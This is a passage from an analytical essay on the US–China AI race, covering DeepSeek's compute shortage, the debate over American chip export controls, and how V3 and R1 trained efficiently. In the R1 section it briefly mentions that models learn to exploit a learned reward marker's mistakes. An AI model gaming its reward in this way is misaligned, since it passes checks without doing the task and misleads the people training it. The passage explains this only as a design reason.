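Liang wanted to cut the lag to six months, and then to three. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, described this as a plan to catch up despite continuing limits on chips. But in the Chinese text Liang expected to do it with "one part in several" of American compute, a much larger share than a twentieth. His target therefore depends on getting more chips as well as using them better. He thought China could not realistically overtake the United States across the board while American compute was still at least ten times greater, but that it might get ahead in a few chosen areas.

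DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. Liang believed the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters for each fragment of text, compared with tens of billions in the largest Chinese models. American companies generally keep these numbers secret, so the 800 billion figure is presumably his guess. He said DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips to train a model that big, plus more for the research beforehand. It could not afford this even if it spent the entire 50 billion yuan.

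Liang then attributed every visible gap to compute, including the gap in talent. He thought Chinese researchers went abroad more or less at random, so the ones who stayed were just as clever. But they had fewer chips, ran fewer experiments and so learned less. Di Dongsheng had feared that the emigration of China's best researchers might decide the contest. If Liang is right, more chips would solve much of that problem.

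Liang called compute the biggest cause, which suited someone raising money to buy chips, but other parts of the talk don't fit that explanation. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, an English translation of some of the questions and answers, includes an answer about post-training, the later rounds of a model's training. Liang said the gap there was mainly in high-quality labelled data, the examples that skilled people prepare by hand. He said that American companies had started earlier, that neither money nor chips limited how fast DeepSeek could catch up, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data. Zheng had also described a shortage of good data. Liang complained too that China had far too many companies building large models, while America had about three, so each Chinese company got only a small share of the available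 chips.

### Liang on scaling, Huawei and monopoly

Liang told the investors that bigger models work better and that only a lack of compute stopped DeepSeek from building them. He disagreed with the many people who in 2025 took DeepSeek as proof that clever engineering had made huge amounts of compute unnecessary. The company chose the size of its models to fit its resources, not because it thought that size was enough. He added that when people in Silicon Valley said scaling had reached its limit, they were talking about Silicon Valley, and that China was still nowhere near that limit. His interest in efficiency was partly an interest in size, because a company that trains more efficiently can train a larger model on the same chips.

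He was more hopeful about Chinese hardware. He expected everyone to see within a year that the software for Huawei's AI chips worked well. Production capacity would then be the only real problem, and it might last two or three years but probably not five. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the big internet companies. Liang said those companies needed the chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

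In 2024 Liang described the American chip bans only as a problem, but in the leaked text he also sees a benefit. He said domestic chips would have trouble replacing Nvidia's if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's freely, but the bans had forced everyone to make Chinese chips work. This supports the state newspapers' claim that sanctions drive innovation, but only for the chip industry and only several years from now. Meanwhile, Liang was trying to spend as much of his money as possible on hardware, nearly all of it from Nvidia.

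Liang said in the talk that anyone who tried to keep the gains from AI for themselves would be "abandoned by history". He was explaining why DeepSeek publishes its models, though the line sounds like a verdict on American ambitions. AI might one day account for a tenth of the world's output, he said, which was far too much for one company to keep. He later argued that a company that wanted 5% of world output would lose to a rival content with 1%, which would lose to one content with 0.1%, until somebody charged too little to survive. DeepSeek applied the same principle to its prices, setting them to recover the cost of its servers in ten months. Liang called this restraint, though he also reckoned it meant a sixfold profit.

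The argument works for companies that sell similar products to customers who can switch. Liang did not claim that it applies to a government that controls the most capable AI and wants power rather than sales. It doesn't, because nobody can undercut such a government.

Liang still believed that moats between companies are temporary. He expected Anthropic's early advantage in programming tools to disappear soon, and thought AI companies would end up differing only in cost, timing and user experience. ChinaTalk interprets him as expecting America to keep its lead in capability for now while China becomes the world's cheap mass producer. He treated arriving a few months late mainly as a commercial disadvantage, though he also expected AI to speed up AI research, which could make those months matter more.

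### Whether the gap is widening

Liang's peers had discussed the gap in public on 10 January 2026, when leading figures from several Chinese laboratories met in Beijing for AGI-Next, a summit hosted by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, even though recent Chinese open-source releases suggested otherwise. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, executives there put American computing infrastructure at ten to a hundred times the size of China's and said that their shortage of computing power forced them to concentrate on current projects. That could by itself widen the gap, because a laboratory that needs most of its chips for the next release has few left for speculative research that might produce a breakthrough.

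At a summit, Justin Lin, technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent". He called even that very optimistic, Liu reported for CNN in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

Lin's answer weakens the Chinese argument less than it seems to, because American advances could keep reaching China quickly even if no Chinese company took the lead. Tang's warning is more serious because, if the lag is growing, copying, efficiency and open weights are no longer bringing advances to China as fast as American laboratories make them.

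Tang's admission was probably sincere. Laboratory heads do have some reason to sound gloomy, since they can blame a chip shortage for disappointing results and cite it when asking for state help. But Zhipu had only just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and its founder had little to gain by telling the market that competitors might be pulling away.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was more optimistic. Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, also spoke at AGI-Next. Later that month its president, Zhang Yutong, told a World Economic Forum panel in Davos that Moonshot had built a model comparable to the best with 1% of the frontier laboratories' resources, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. She did not explain what she counted as resources or which models she meant. She may have been describing much the same situation that Liang called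 being one to two years behind, since both companies got fairly close to the American leaders with a small fraction of their compute.

In the spring of 2026, Chinese companies had a new American model to worry about, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Yang, Liu and Osawa reported in the technology publication The Information that alarm over the model had led DeepSeek to seek outside money (*Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*). Liang gave the investors a different reason, saying that losing staff was the company's greatest risk and that the round had reduced it by giving employees valuable share options. Both explanations could be true, particularly as he planned to spend the money on chips.

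Liang may have discussed Mythos in the talk. An investor asked about catching up with something that the software transcribed as "MILES" or "MIS", and also mentioned an "Office" level. The Low Down took Miles to be DeepSeek's own training system, but the exchange makes more sense if the software mistranscribed Mythos and Opus, two of Anthropic's models. In that case, Liang called matching Opus a fairly certain target and matching Mythos only a goal. In another garbled passage, he seems to say that DeepSeek would end up close to a competitor's existing models of similar size but was still far behind the competitor's larger, unpublished model. To match that model, DeepSeek would need a much bigger one, which it could start training no earlier than the end of 2026.

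If this reading is correct, it helps reconcile Tang's view with that of the optimists. Chinese laboratories could be closing in on the models that American companies sell to everyone while falling further behind the models those companies hold back.

### Whether the frontier is the right contest

Huang Ping, who teaches at Zheng's school in Shenzhen, accepts that America leads and advises China not to organise its policy around closing the gap. In a September 2025 essay, which appears in English in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, he wrote that China is weak at going "from 0 to 1" (inventing something new) and strong at going "from 1 to 10" (improving an invention and selling it on a large scale). High-speed rail, mobile payments and electric cars all followed this pattern. Huang criticised experts who had "blind" confidence in Chinese innovation. His team had spent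 two years visiting research institutes and companies in two of China's richest regions, and found scientists and managers much less impressed with China's technology than the public was.

Huang did think that DeepSeek had narrowed the gap. In his account, the United States was a full generation ahead until 2023, but the two countries had been in the same generation since the release of DeepSeek's V2 in 2024. America was still clearly ahead in general-purpose models and chip design, while China competed on cost and applications. He called this a stalemate and expected a long tug-of-war in which neither side dominated. He thought China should aim for rough parity in the areas that matter most and should not try to crush its opponent. He wanted the government to spend less on basic research and to help by having its departments and state companies buy AI, which would give firms a reason to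 improve their products.

Huang agreed that no country would soon achieve complete dominance. But he departed from the Chinese argument by taking seriously the American idea of a decisive contest, writing that whoever first reached the commanding heights of computing power, algorithms and data might set the rules for the future digital world. Anyone who believes that should worry about leaving invention to others, because "1 to 10" works only while someone else's "1" remains available. Huang recommended making the most of being a follower, whereas Liang had said in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it learned to be original.

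Huang's explanation for the weakness, that Chinese culture values useful knowledge over knowledge for its own sake, is also doubtful. The essay credits V2 with cutting costs through a new design, and Liang's researchers spend about half their time on whatever interests them. If they invent less than American researchers, a shortage of chips for experiments is a simpler explanation than culture.

Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy at Nankai University, made a related argument on the Davos panel, noting that the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 does not mention AGI. He thinks Beijing understands that AGI is important but puts more emphasis on getting AI into production and daily life. The plan aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country can meet such targets with year-old models, so a lag at the frontier hardly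 affects them.

The plan is good evidence of what Beijing wants from AI in the next few years, but weaker evidence that it has decided the frontier doesn't matter. In a staged debate from early 2025 about whether China was racing to AGI, ChinaTalk cited a $47 billion state fund for semiconductors and a 2023 Politburo call to develop "artificial general intelligence", although the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. It concluded that policymakers wanted practical results, while founders such as DeepSeek's Liang and Yang Zhilin hoped to build AGI. The two groups have since moved a little closer together. The state's AI investment fund put 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek's 2026 round, a small share of the total. Liang tells investors that AGI is the company's goal and that everything it sells along the way is a by-product.

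## The Western reply that computing power still decides who leads

American defenders of the export controls largely agree with Liang Wenfeng that a shortage of advanced chips holds DeepSeek back. They accept that ideas in AI spread quickly. But advanced chips don't, and they argue that the country with the most chips gets the most out of every idea, including those that DeepSeek publishes openly. They take R1 as evidence that Chinese engineers are very good and that Washington was slow to close loopholes, not that compute has stopped mattering.

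### Amodei's two worlds

Amodei set out this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, within days of the fall in Nvidia's shares. He began with scaling laws, which he had helped to document while at OpenAI. He supposed that a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20% of important programming tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. If a new technique then halves the compute required, a developer can reach 40% for $5 million. Amodei thought developers would spend at least as much as before and train a smarter model, because smarter models are worth so much more. People tend to assume instead that the developer will save the other $5 million.

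He then argued that DeepSeek had not made training unusually cheap. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, so matching the American models of a year earlier should cost about a quarter as much. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, by a factor of about two in compute, so an eightfold saving would be normal. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, against $5.6 million for V3. If that means $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, a smaller saving than the eightfold one he considered normal.

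This result depends on the guess of fourfold a year. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated 1.68-fold a year for algorithms alone, and at that rate V3 would have beaten the trend comfortably, but progress had probably sped up since then. CSIS cites a later estimate of threefold a year from the research institute Epoch AI, and that rate would still put V3 roughly on trend. The factor of two is harder to check because it is one company head's judgement of a competitor's product.

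Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and R1 much less interesting. In his view, R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that nobody had spent much on it. Spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could build a reasoning model too. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

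His forecast of one AI power or two, which the Chinese engineer disputed, was about AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". He thought building such AI would require millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have enough chips by then. If China did too, the world would be bipolar; if not, unipolar, "at least temporarily".

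Amodei was less certain than the engineer's summary suggested. He said it was unclear whether a unipolar world would last, though a temporary lead might become durable if AI helped build better AI. He also did not expect a bipolar world to stay balanced, because he feared that China, with equally good AI, would put more talent and money into military uses and use its large industrial base to take "a commanding lead". This gives him a second reason for the controls that does not depend on AI improving itself.

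Amodei also argued that smuggling could not supply millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth about $1 billion. Smugglers can hide trade on that scale, he wrote, but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that restates his case, mentions a later prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers, still well below $10 billion. But the paper also describes how Chinese companies can use restricted American chips without smuggling them. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on such chips in South-East Asian data centres, which they could do because American law controlled the sale of chips but not the renting of time on them.

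Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek and benefits from rules that keep chips from Chinese laboratories. He said he would leave aside the threat to American companies, and he accepted DeepSeek's reported training cost. But his claim that DeepSeek was not substantially more short of resources than American companies is hard to reconcile with Liang's statement that the chip bans were his company's main problem. If Amodei was right, R1 doesn't show that a laboratory can do without chips, but it doesn't show that the controls were working either, because they had hardly constrained the best laboratory in China.

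### Why the controls might take years to work

Gregory Allen, who wrote the March 2025 study for CSIS, attributed much of DeepSeek's success to flaws in the first chip rules. The officials who drafted them thought Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed within the limits. They did not know that Nvidia could alter finished chips by blowing tiny fuses inside them, which is how it turned the A100 into the A800. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, ten months before it acted. In the year the loophole stayed open, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though some of the chips were not for AI. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s more than a year after the government banned their sale.

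In January 2025, Huang and Lennart Heim, who led compute research at the American policy institute RAND, similarly argued that real restrictions had begun only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them ineffective. Ashley Lin and Heim wrote in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that without the loophole in the first rules, DeepSeek would have had to use Nvidia's H20, a chip with less than a sixth of the H100's processing power.

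A company can keep using the chips it already owns after a ban, so the effect comes later, when American laboratories move to better chips that Chinese laboratories cannot buy. Allen therefore expected the controls to matter most over the next few rounds of growth, as developers increased their compute tenfold and then a hundredfold.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) shared the Chinese state newspapers' view that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. Allen partly agreed, since DeepSeek had concentrated on methods that suited the H800's slower data exchange. But he pointed out that American companies were pursuing efficiency too, and that High-Flyer had done so before there were any controls. He also thought that China might already have been ahead if it had had unlimited chips, though this can't be tested.

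His third answer, which is stronger, is that the controls give American laboratories more compute even if scarcity does make Chinese engineers more inventive. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so nearly every chip it did not sell to China went to someone else, usually in the United States. The argument holds only while Nvidia has more orders than it can fill.

Lin and Heim added that if scarcity led to more innovation than abundance, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. They compared developing a model to a chemical experiment in which most mixtures fail, so the laboratory that can try more of them finds more good ones. Anthropic puts this most strongly, describing algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". If that is right, a shortage of chips also slows the discovery of methods meant to make up for it.

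Allen also answered the Chinese argument about copying. American laboratories can read DeepSeek's papers and use its methods on far more chips, he argued, but DeepSeek cannot copy their data centres. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines for making the most advanced chips, and China has no access to them. ASML's chief executive thought this would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. Allen therefore expected advantage in AI to depend less on secrets and more on hardware.

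But Allen did not think the hardware advantage was secure. Amodei had asked whether China could get millions of chips, and Allen answered that it would within a year or two if Huawei's Ascend chips counted. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had already made more than two million processor dies, the silicon pieces inside AI chips, for companies secretly acting for Huawei. The resulting chips would be much worse than Nvidia's for training and have weaker software. Which of Amodei's two worlds comes about therefore depends on the quality of China's chips as well as their number.

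### Compute for a whole economy

Heim expected Chinese models to catch up with American ones during 2025, and he didn't think it would matter much. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but cannot make many products or supply a large market. Even American AI companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a national shortage of chips mostly limits how many laboratories can compete, how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve.

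Heim suggested thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees". With roughly ten times as much compute as China, the United States could put ten times as many to work in factories, drug discovery and AI research. A chart in the same article shows a smaller gap, with the United States holding 77% of compute and China 12%, a ratio of about six.

Other estimates vary too, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to one estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that even on generous assumptions, Huawei would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026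 and 2% in 2027. The CFR comparison leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own or rent, so it understates the computing power available to them.

If a Chinese laboratory released the world's best model now, it would count heavily against Amodei's forecast but less against Heim's argument. Heim could say that he had expected something like it and that American companies could still run far more copies of their own models. But he would then have to give up the claim that a lead in compute guarantees a lead in models.

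### McGuire on DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, and stock markets barely reacted. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, CFR senior fellow Chris McGuire called V4 evidence that the American lead was holding and that export controls worked. DeepSeek's technical paper said that V4 was about three to six months behind the best models, which McGuire considered broadly consistent with other estimates of about seven months.

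McGuire also argued that V4 depended heavily on American technology. Government officials said DeepSeek had trained it on smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Unlike the V3 paper, the V4 paper did not name the chips DeepSeek used. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer the larger version of V4 to most customers. McGuire concluded that closing the remaining loopholes could give the United States a lead "measured in years, not months".

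The claim that the lead is holding is well supported, since DeepSeek itself said it was behind. It is harder to show that the controls are the reason. American companies also have more money and started earlier, and Liang told his investors that those companies had better training data. The prediction of a lead of years is even more doubtful, because it concerns a policy that no government has fully tried. CSIS thought a lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic, even with extremely aggressive controls. Anthropic thinks 12 to 24 months may be possible.

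In April McGuire thought the gap might be widening, because American companies were using AI to speed up their research. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. At the end of that month, in the CFR interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire put China six to eight months behind and said it was "not falling further behind" and was becoming more dependent on American technology. The White House had said that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand and on data taken from American models.

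These releases also count against part of Amodei's forecast. He had expected that only a few companies could make good reasoning models once spending rose. Fifteen months later, by McGuire's account, Moonshot and Zhipu had models about as good as V4. Both companies were behind the American leaders but still competing.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* raises a more direct objection. It estimates that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. McGuire estimates a much larger gap, but if the gap narrowed at all during those years, the controls did not produce the widening lead their supporters hope for. Supporters can answer that controls take time to work. That was a good answer in early 2025, but it is weaker now, three years after the October 2023 rules, and they increasingly blame evasion instead.

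Distillation has become much more important in their argument as a result. Amodei took no position in January 2025 on whether DeepSeek had learned from American models. By May 2026 Anthropic described distillation and evasive access to chips as the two ways Chinese laboratories stayed close, and the lead of 12 to 24 months it hoped for depended on blocking both. McGuire doubts that the United States can fully stop distillation, and he wants to deny Chinese companies the compute they need for the rest of training and for serving customers.

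### What stricter controls could do

The American government has recently closed one of the largest loopholes. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, a new Commerce Department rule bars Chinese AI developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres. The note estimates that if Washington enforced this rule, stopped smuggling and withdrew permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the American advantage in compute would rise from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027.

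By 2030 Chinese chip factories could matter as much as American policy. If they expanded slowly, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China under strict controls, and five times as much if Washington let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. If they expanded quickly, the advantage would be five times under strict controls and three times with cloud rental. Strict controls therefore widen the American lead most if China struggles to make its own chips. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang argues that the controls also give China more reason to succeed in making its own, although Nvidia plainly has an interest in selling chips, just as Anthropic has in restricting them.

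Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the choice depends on timing. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he mocked Anthropic for moving the arrival of transformative AI from 2026–2027 to 2028. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic expects such AI to have arrived by 2028, not to first appear that year. But Ding's larger point doesn't depend on the exact date. If AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power, China will have time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may do more harm than good. Ding also objected that Anthropic's paper considered only two futures, one with democracies far ahead and one with China close behind.

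The four supporters of controls are not independent of one another either. Allen quotes Amodei's essay and thanks Heim for comments on a draft, and Anthropic uses the same percentages for Huawei's output as CFR.

### What the two sides still dispute

Amodei conceded that DeepSeek had produced "genuine and impressive innovations", and McGuire thought V4 showed that Chinese laboratories were largely keeping pace in algorithmic efficiency. Amodei and the others also accept that any known capability gets cheaper over time. RAND estimated that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months for 12 years. They therefore come close to accepting the weaker form of the Chinese prediction, that each particular capability eventually becomes common.

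None of them claims that the controls can stop Chinese progress altogether. Allen wrote that they could "at best slow and disrupt" it, and Lin and Heim called them cumulative constraints rather than absolute barriers. Even the AI Futures Project, which writes that "it all comes down to compute", expects only a modest lead. Its *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028.

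Four disputed questions remain:

1. **Does efficiency replace computing power?** Wu and the Chinese state newspapers think that better software can make up for missing chips. Amodei and Heim think it makes each chip more valuable, and so helps whoever has the most.
2. **How long is the American lead?** Asia Society's two to three months and McGuire's six to eight describe very different contests, and Liang's estimates are mostly longer still. People also disagree about whether the gap is growing.
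3. **Can followers keep following?** Chinese laboratories have stayed close with the help of published methods, distillation and American chips. Anthropic thinks that governments can close enough of these routes to matter, while the engineer who answered Amodei thought the spread of AI was irreversible.
4. **Could a lead of a few months be decisive?** Amodei thinks it might be if AI can build better AI. Ding expects the effects on national power to come slowly, and Michael Horowitz puts more weight on who adopts AI fastest.

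## Does efficient training replace computing power?

DeepSeek published most of its engineering, so outsiders can check where its savings came from. The savings were real, but a company with more chips can use the same methods. How much these methods help also depends on what the chips are used for. A developer needs computing power for a model's final training run, for the experiments that show how to train it, and for running it for customers.

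### How V3 got by on less

Language models process text in fragments called tokens, each about as long as a short word. In a conventional model, every token passes through every parameter. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses 37 billion of them, about one in eighteen, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

Mixture of experts makes this possible. Most of a model's parameters sit in blocks that process each token separately. DeepSeek split most of these blocks into 256 small networks each, called "routed experts", and added one shared expert that handles every token. A router scores how well each routed expert suits the token and picks the eight highest-scoring ones, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes. The model then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

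If the router keeps sending tokens to the same few experts, the chips that hold them have too much work while other chips sit idle. Developers usually penalise uneven routing during training, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only where tokens go. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

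A conventional model with 671 billion parameters would need about eighteen times as much computation per token as V3, but it would probably also be better. The fair comparison is with a smaller conventional model of the same quality, and V3 saves much less computation against that. The chips running V3 must also hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, because the model may use any of them for the next token.

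DeepSeek also saved memory in attention, the part of the model that uses earlier text. For every earlier token, the model stores lists of numbers called keys and values to avoid recomputing them. V3 has 128 attention "heads", and the standard design would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every head, or 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek instead stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values, and another 64 that record the token's position. The total is 576 numbers, less than 2% of the standard amount, based on the dimensions in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025).

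V3 has 61 layers and accepts up to about 128,000 tokens at a time. At two bytes per number, a conversation of that length needs about 9 gigabytes of memory instead of 512, and an H800 chip has 80. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, since many developers had already found less drastic ways to reduce this memory use. The saving helps mainly when the model is running, because each chip can serve more users at once.

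DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in training with 8-bit numbers, where most developers used 16-bit ones. Each number takes half the memory, and chips of the H800's generation can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. But eight bits can represent only 256 values, so rounding errors are larger and can build up over weeks of training. DeepSeek kept higher precision for the more sensitive steps. It says V3 was the first proof that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model.

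Another saving responded directly to the export controls. V3's experts are spread across many machines, so data about each token constantly travels between chips, and Nvidia had slowed the H800's data exchange to comply with the American rules. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled most of these transfers to happen while the chips were calculating, so the chips rarely had to wait. This is probably the best example of what Wu called using software to compensate for hardware. But it only had to make up for slow connections, because the H800 had kept its full processing power.

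### How R1 learned to reason

R1-Zero, the version of R1 that learned without worked examples, started from V3's base model. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic. Simple programs marked the answers by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the code on test cases, and gave some credit for laying out the reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a second AI model to mark these answers, partly because models learn to exploit an AI marker's mistakes and partly because retraining the marker takes more compute.

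Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, which requires some idea of how well the model should have done. The usual method, proximal policy optimization, trains another large network to predict this. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, uses the average of the 16 answers and so does without the extra network. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the formula for the advantage of answer *i*, which decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

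Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here r is the reward an answer received and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. The full training formula also limits how much any one step can change the model.

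In each training step, the model learned from 512 answers to 32 questions. After 10,400 steps it had learned from about 5.3 million answers, and its score on an American mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek already had one from V3's big training run. R1-Zero also learned to write much longer answers, using hundreds and then thousands of tokens to check its work and try other approaches. The training method was cheap, but these longer answers made the model more expensive to run.

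### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's famous cost figure of $5.576 million is an estimate that multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours of training by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final rounds of training took 5,000.

The number of chip-hours is plausible. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. To do this in 2.664 million chip-hours, each H800 had to average about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed with 16-bit numbers. Well-run clusters ordinarily reach that speed, so DeepSeek didn't need a secret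 stock of chips for this run, even if it owned other chips.

The dollar figure is much less informative. DeepSeek says it leaves out earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and any failed runs before the final one. DeepSeek did not rent its 2,048 H800s by the hour, and buying them would have cost about $41 million at the price implied by Amodei's figures (about $1 billion for 50,000 chips). DeepSeek also trained V3 to reason partly with the outputs of an early model in the R1 series, and the table presumably leaves out that model's cost.

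Repeating the final run would cost roughly $5.6 million for someone who already had the data, the software and the training recipe. That figure still matters to the argument about followers, because DeepSeek published much of the recipe.

### Why cheaper training helps the leader too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had analysed this situation more than a year before R1. Heim is the same researcher who later answered DeepSeek's admirers from RAND. In their model, a developer spends an amount of money *i* on training. The price of hardware determines how many operations that buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how good a model those operations produce:

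performance = f_algorithms(f_hardware(i))

As both functions improve every year, developers need less money to reach any given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Developers who spend as much as before also get a better model, which the paper calls the performance effect.

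Suppose a large company, a smaller one and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget, and some new ability appears once a model is good enough. As training gets more efficient, the large company reaches the ability first, then the smaller company, and eventually the hobbyist. By then the large company's models are far better, and the three are still in the same order.

The Chinese writers who celebrated R1 were describing the access effect, while Amodei was describing the performance effect. The same improvements produce both effects, so evidence that DeepSeek trained cheaply doesn't show which side is right about who leads. It would be evidence against an American lead only if the Americans couldn't use the same methods or had nothing to gain from a better model.

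Pilz and colleagues considered both possibilities. On some tasks, performance reaches a ceiling and followers catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is now worth almost nothing. Many of the uses that Di Dongsheng recommended for AI, such as in ports and mines, may reach such a ceiling fairly soon. In direct contests, however, a small advantage can be decisive. A stock trader whose program is slightly faster can take most of the profit, and a lawyer with a slightly better argument wins the case. Cyberattack and defence look more like these contests than like tasks with a ceiling.

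The paper's model starts with three simplifying assumptions, which the paper later drops: budgets stay fixed, everyone learns of new methods at once, and developers can use only models they trained themselves. In practice, the biggest companies have increased their spending fastest and keep their best methods secret, which widens the lead. Open weights narrow it, since a follower can download a model instead of paying to train one. The paper's curves are illustrations not based on data, so the paper explains why efficiency need not remove a lead, but not how long the lead should be.

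### How long a twentyfold shortage should last

A rough calculation can supply a length. Suppose that the leader has just trained a model and that a follower has one twentieth of the leader's compute, the ratio Liang gave his investors. If the follower's compute stays the same and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the follower can match that model after

ln 20 / ln 6 ≈ 1.7 years.

If its compute also grows fourfold a year, its effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows 24-fold, and the wait falls to

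ln 20 / ln 24 ≈ 0.94 years, or about 11 months.

These results are close to Liang's own estimate of one to two years.

While the follower is catching up with that model, the leader is training better ones. If efficiency and compute grow at the same rates for both, the follower stays 11 months behind and the leader keeps twenty times as much effective compute. Faster progress in shared methods would shorten the lag, but the leader would still have its twentyfold advantage and would make more progress in each month of its remaining lead. A shrinking lag is therefore weak evidence that a lead matters less.

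The result is sensitive to the rate of efficiency gains, particularly if the follower cannot get more chips:

| Efficiency gain per year | Lag if the follower's compute is fixed | Lag if the follower's compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 52 months | 17 months |
| Sixfold | 20 months | 11 months |
| Ninefold | 16 months | 10 months |
| Fiftyfold | 9 months | 7 months |

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they compared models within three of Meta's Llama families. The models in each family shared the same methods and data but differed in size, so the differences in their scores showed the effect of compute alone. They then calculated how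 much the best models had improved beyond what more compute would explain.

Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the Llama families, which have four models each and produced quite different estimates. When the team looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was ninefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier range of two- to sixfold. Sixfold is a reasonable guess, but it is too uncertain to calculate a lag to the nearest month.

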